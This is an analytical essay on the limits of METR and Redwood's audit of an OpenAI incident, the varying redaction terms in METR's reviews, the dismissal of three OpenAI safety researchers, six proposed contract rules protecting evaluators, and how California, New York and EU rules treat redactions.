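Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on September 9 that OpenAI appeared to have restricted the audit. He cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms, provided data on a single week and limited other access. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had seen the complete logs. The published audit report largely supports the claim about a single week. The formal scope was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

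Some critics went further and argued that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it, choose its questions and decide whether to invite the reviewers back. They wanted something closer to an air crash investigation, in which the investigators do not need the airline's consent. One critic thought METR should have withdrawn when it could not examine events outside the agreed dates.

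When Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs, the company's August 31 reply pointed him to several sources, including the METR and Redwood report. Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. The report covers only a few questions about a few weeks, so it cannot replace the logs, however honest it is.

The investigators answered much of this criticism in the report, which has "brief" in its title and several pages on its own limits. They wrote that OpenAI was very forthcoming, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and set an excellent precedent by involving outsiders while its own inquiry was ongoing. To explain its restrictions, OpenAI told the team that the dates matched the start and end of the relevant activity, and that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had shut it down after the incident.

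On this evidence, the investigators were independent in how they read the data, but not in what they could study or publish. Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, so METR was probably right to stay. But whether it was right depends on readers noticing those limits, and a busy reader who sees "independent" in a title may miss them.

### Terms that change from one report to the next

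The terms of METR's reviews have varied widely. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, but the scope was intentionally narrow under OpenAI's guidelines, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the four companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

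| METR's work | What the company could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review it before publication | That the cuts did not affect conclusions or tone |
| gpt-oss-120b, October 2025 | Approve or refuse it | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve the release of non-public evidence | That no unmarked cut was important to its conclusions |
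| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or refuse it | That communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | The same as in May, with cuts marked in the text |

The table shows no steady trend towards independence. METR had its best terms in May, when four companies took part under the same rules, and a month later it needed a communications team's approval again. Developers may find it harder to insist on special treatment when their competitors have accepted a common standard.

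METR's disclosure of the cuts has improved more clearly. In 2025, readers of the GPT-5 report learned exactly what was missing only from an online comment Sato wrote in answer to a question. The cuts were minor, and one of them, the removal of longer extracts from the model's reasoning, resembles the later limit on quotations. In August 2026, readers could see such cuts marked where they occurred.

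### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to explain records and mention ones the evaluators haven't thought to request. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. A few weeks after their report appeared, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

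Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI said in person, but not in writing, that the firing was over the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told the firing was over access to an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting work, and that the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it.

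According to Balesni's account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it had lost trust in Balesni because of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and implied that Balesni had leaked intellectual property. Balesni denied this. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

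OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included continued access for outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

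Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and an employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private. The three may have broken rules that any company would enforce. But employees who stayed at OpenAI have to decide how freely to talk to evaluators, and they have heard one colleague report losing a job over contact with METR without learning which message was the problem. Cautious employees who don't know what the rules allow will tell evaluators much less than they could.

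The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. METR's work did not end, since OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November. Restrictions on auditors are harder to rule out, because critics of the assessor programme complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

### Six protective rules

An evaluator can negotiate rules that weaken these pressures or at least make them visible. Each rule addresses a particular abuse, and a determined developer can get around any of them.

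**Requiring a reason for every passage** prevents a developer from withholding a whole chapter on the basis of one claim. American information law has required something similar since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which Robert Vaughn, a law professor, sued for government reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to itemise what it was withholding and connect each part to a specific exemption, rather than simply assert that the documents as a whole were exempt. The resulting list, called a Vaughn index, lets a judge, or an opponent who has not seen the documents, find the weakest claims and challenge them.

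The rule doesn't guarantee good reasons. Agencies often fill an index with stock phrases, and "IP" as a reason has the same weakness. In a useful entry, the developer would state who could do what with the passage, as the new-ability test requires. If a full explanation would reveal the secret, the developer can give it to the reviewer in confidence and publish a shorter one. The rule also doesn't cover requests to change the tone, unless the developer has to list those too.

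**Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a passage cut helps the reviewer.** Otherwise, a developer can win by creating doubt, because an evaluator can rarely prove that a passage is harmless. The Freedom of Information Act puts the burden on the government agency in court disputes, and the European Medicines Agency puts a similar burden on drug companies.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer can lead a reviewer to publish dangerous details when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a reviewer has 100 disputed passages and can confidently decide 60. Of the other 40, eight are dangerous, but the reviewer can't tell which. If the developer bears the burden, the reviewer publishes all 40, including the eight. If the evaluator bears it, the reviewer withholds all 40, including 32 harmless ones. Publishing is clearly better if the worst outcome is a rude chatbot, but not if it is a pandemic.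 So the developer should generally bear the burden, but the reviewer should be able to withhold a passage for a short, fixed period when publishing it by mistake could be catastrophic.

**Fixing the confidential categories before anyone knows the results** stops a developer from claiming, after a bad result, that the subject was always confidential. Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR rely on predefined categories. But a category fixed early can still be too broad to be useful. OpenAI settled its right to redact "any non-public information" before the investigators arrived, and that covered nearly everything. Some dangers are also impossible to foresee, so the agreement needs a way to add a category, preferably with the consent of someone outside the company.

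The scope of a review should also be agreed before an incident. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions afterward, when OpenAI knew much more than METR about what had happened. A standing agreement could list the questions an evaluator may ask after any serious incident.

A guaranteed right to state overall conclusions means an evaluator can always publish its answer to the main question, even if the developer removes all the evidence. METR did not have this right at OpenAI in August. In November, Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and specialists made good use of them.

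An evaluator's right to announce its overall conclusions is less useful if the developer chose what to test. For example, an evaluator that may announce whether a filter works still can't report on a monitor it wasn't allowed to test. A few overall results are also dangerous to publish, even without details, so the right should let a reviewer require vaguer wording or a delay until the problem is fixed, but not block the result entirely.

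A reviewer can better resist pressure from the developer if it has the right to say that material evidence is missing. This stops the developer from making a weakly supported conclusion look complete. It also gives the reviewer some leverage, because such a note may embarrass the developer more than the evidence would. The reviewer should publish a statement about missing evidence every time, even when nothing was cut. Otherwise the developer can object that publishing one is unusual and hostile.

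A redaction statement usually covers only what the evaluator wrote and the developer removed. The one from August 2026 doesn't cover records that the team never saw, questions outside the scope, or sentences that the investigators softened themselves. Much of that information is elsewhere in the report, but a reader has to look for it. A fuller statement, with invented numbers, might read: "OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions. It made 12 cuts, all on commercial grounds, and two of them weaken the evidence for our third finding. We changed the emphasis of four passages at its request." METR came close to this when it published both versions of its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and explained the differences.

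**A deadline after which silence means release** prevents a developer from burying a report by never answering. What happens when the deadline passes matters more than the date itself. American agencies normally have 20 working days to answer an information request, and they often miss the deadline. The requester can then sue, but the documents stay secret in the meantime. An evaluator needs a rule that lets it publish if the developer has not objected to specific passages by the deadline.

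OpenAI's response times in August suggest that a week or two would be a realistic limit for the developer to review each draft. A developer could still object to everything just before the deadline. To discourage this, the agreement can specify that only properly explained objections go to the release reviewer and that the evaluator may publish the undisputed parts immediately. The developer should get more time if it is fixing a weakness that the report would reveal.

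None of the six rules prevents a developer from ending the relationship next year. Access for a fixed term would help, because an evaluator with 18 months left on its agreement can risk angering the developer. Giving several evaluators access would also help, because the developer could not silence criticism by dropping one of them. But an evaluator that hopes for a renewal will become more cautious as the term runs out, and only a legal right of access would remove the worry about losing it. Blumenthal's letter calls for mandatory independent audits, though its reason is that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit ahead of public safety.

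### What the law requires

Three legal instruments now deal with redactions in AI safety documents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

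| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Much the same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer describe its cuts? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, in the same way | No specific duty |
| What happens to the full text? | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it | The EU's AI Office receives it |
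| Is reputation a ground? | Not listed, but not expressly excluded | Not listed, but not expressly excluded | Not listed, but the commercial ground might stretch to cover it |

None of the three explicitly bans redactions made to prevent embarrassment, as the American secrecy order does for classification. In California and New York, leaving reputation off the list of permitted purposes has mostly the same effect, because a developer may redact only what is necessary for a listed purpose. A company that admitted to redacting a failed test because it looked bad would have no legal basis for doing so.

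A company that gave another reason would be harder to catch. Under SB 53, nobody reviews the cuts before publication. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but must first suspect that a violation occurred. The duty to keep the full text matters because it preserves the evidence for a later investigation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban might apply to a document whose cuts mislead readers, even if the developer could find a permitted ground for each cut.

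The European wording does less to stop a company from withholding results that would hurt its reputation. A company could reasonably describe a poor test result as "sensitive commercial information", since customers might leave if they saw it. But the AI Office receives safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, so it can compare them with the published versions without waiting for a scandal.

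The code also contains the only one of the three deadlines that protects outside researchers. Companies that sign it must give some independent evaluators access to monitor models already on the market. The companies may not take legal action against those evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. Normally, the companies also may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. They can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk, which is a security reason and not a reputational one.

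California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly regulate documents that developers publish themselves, and do not set the terms on which an evaluator working inside a company may publish its own report. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but does not require developers to let those evaluators speak freely. The EU code requires companies to include available outside reports when they report to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. OpenAI could therefore reserve the right to cut any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, even though SB 53 would not let it cut its own safety framework so freely.

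California's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover an employee who reports the same danger to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Developers and evaluators could close part of the gap without a new law by replacing "any non-public information" in their contracts with SB 53's list of grounds for redaction. The contracts should also say that embarrassment is never a ground, and should name someone other than the developer to decide what counts as a trade secret.
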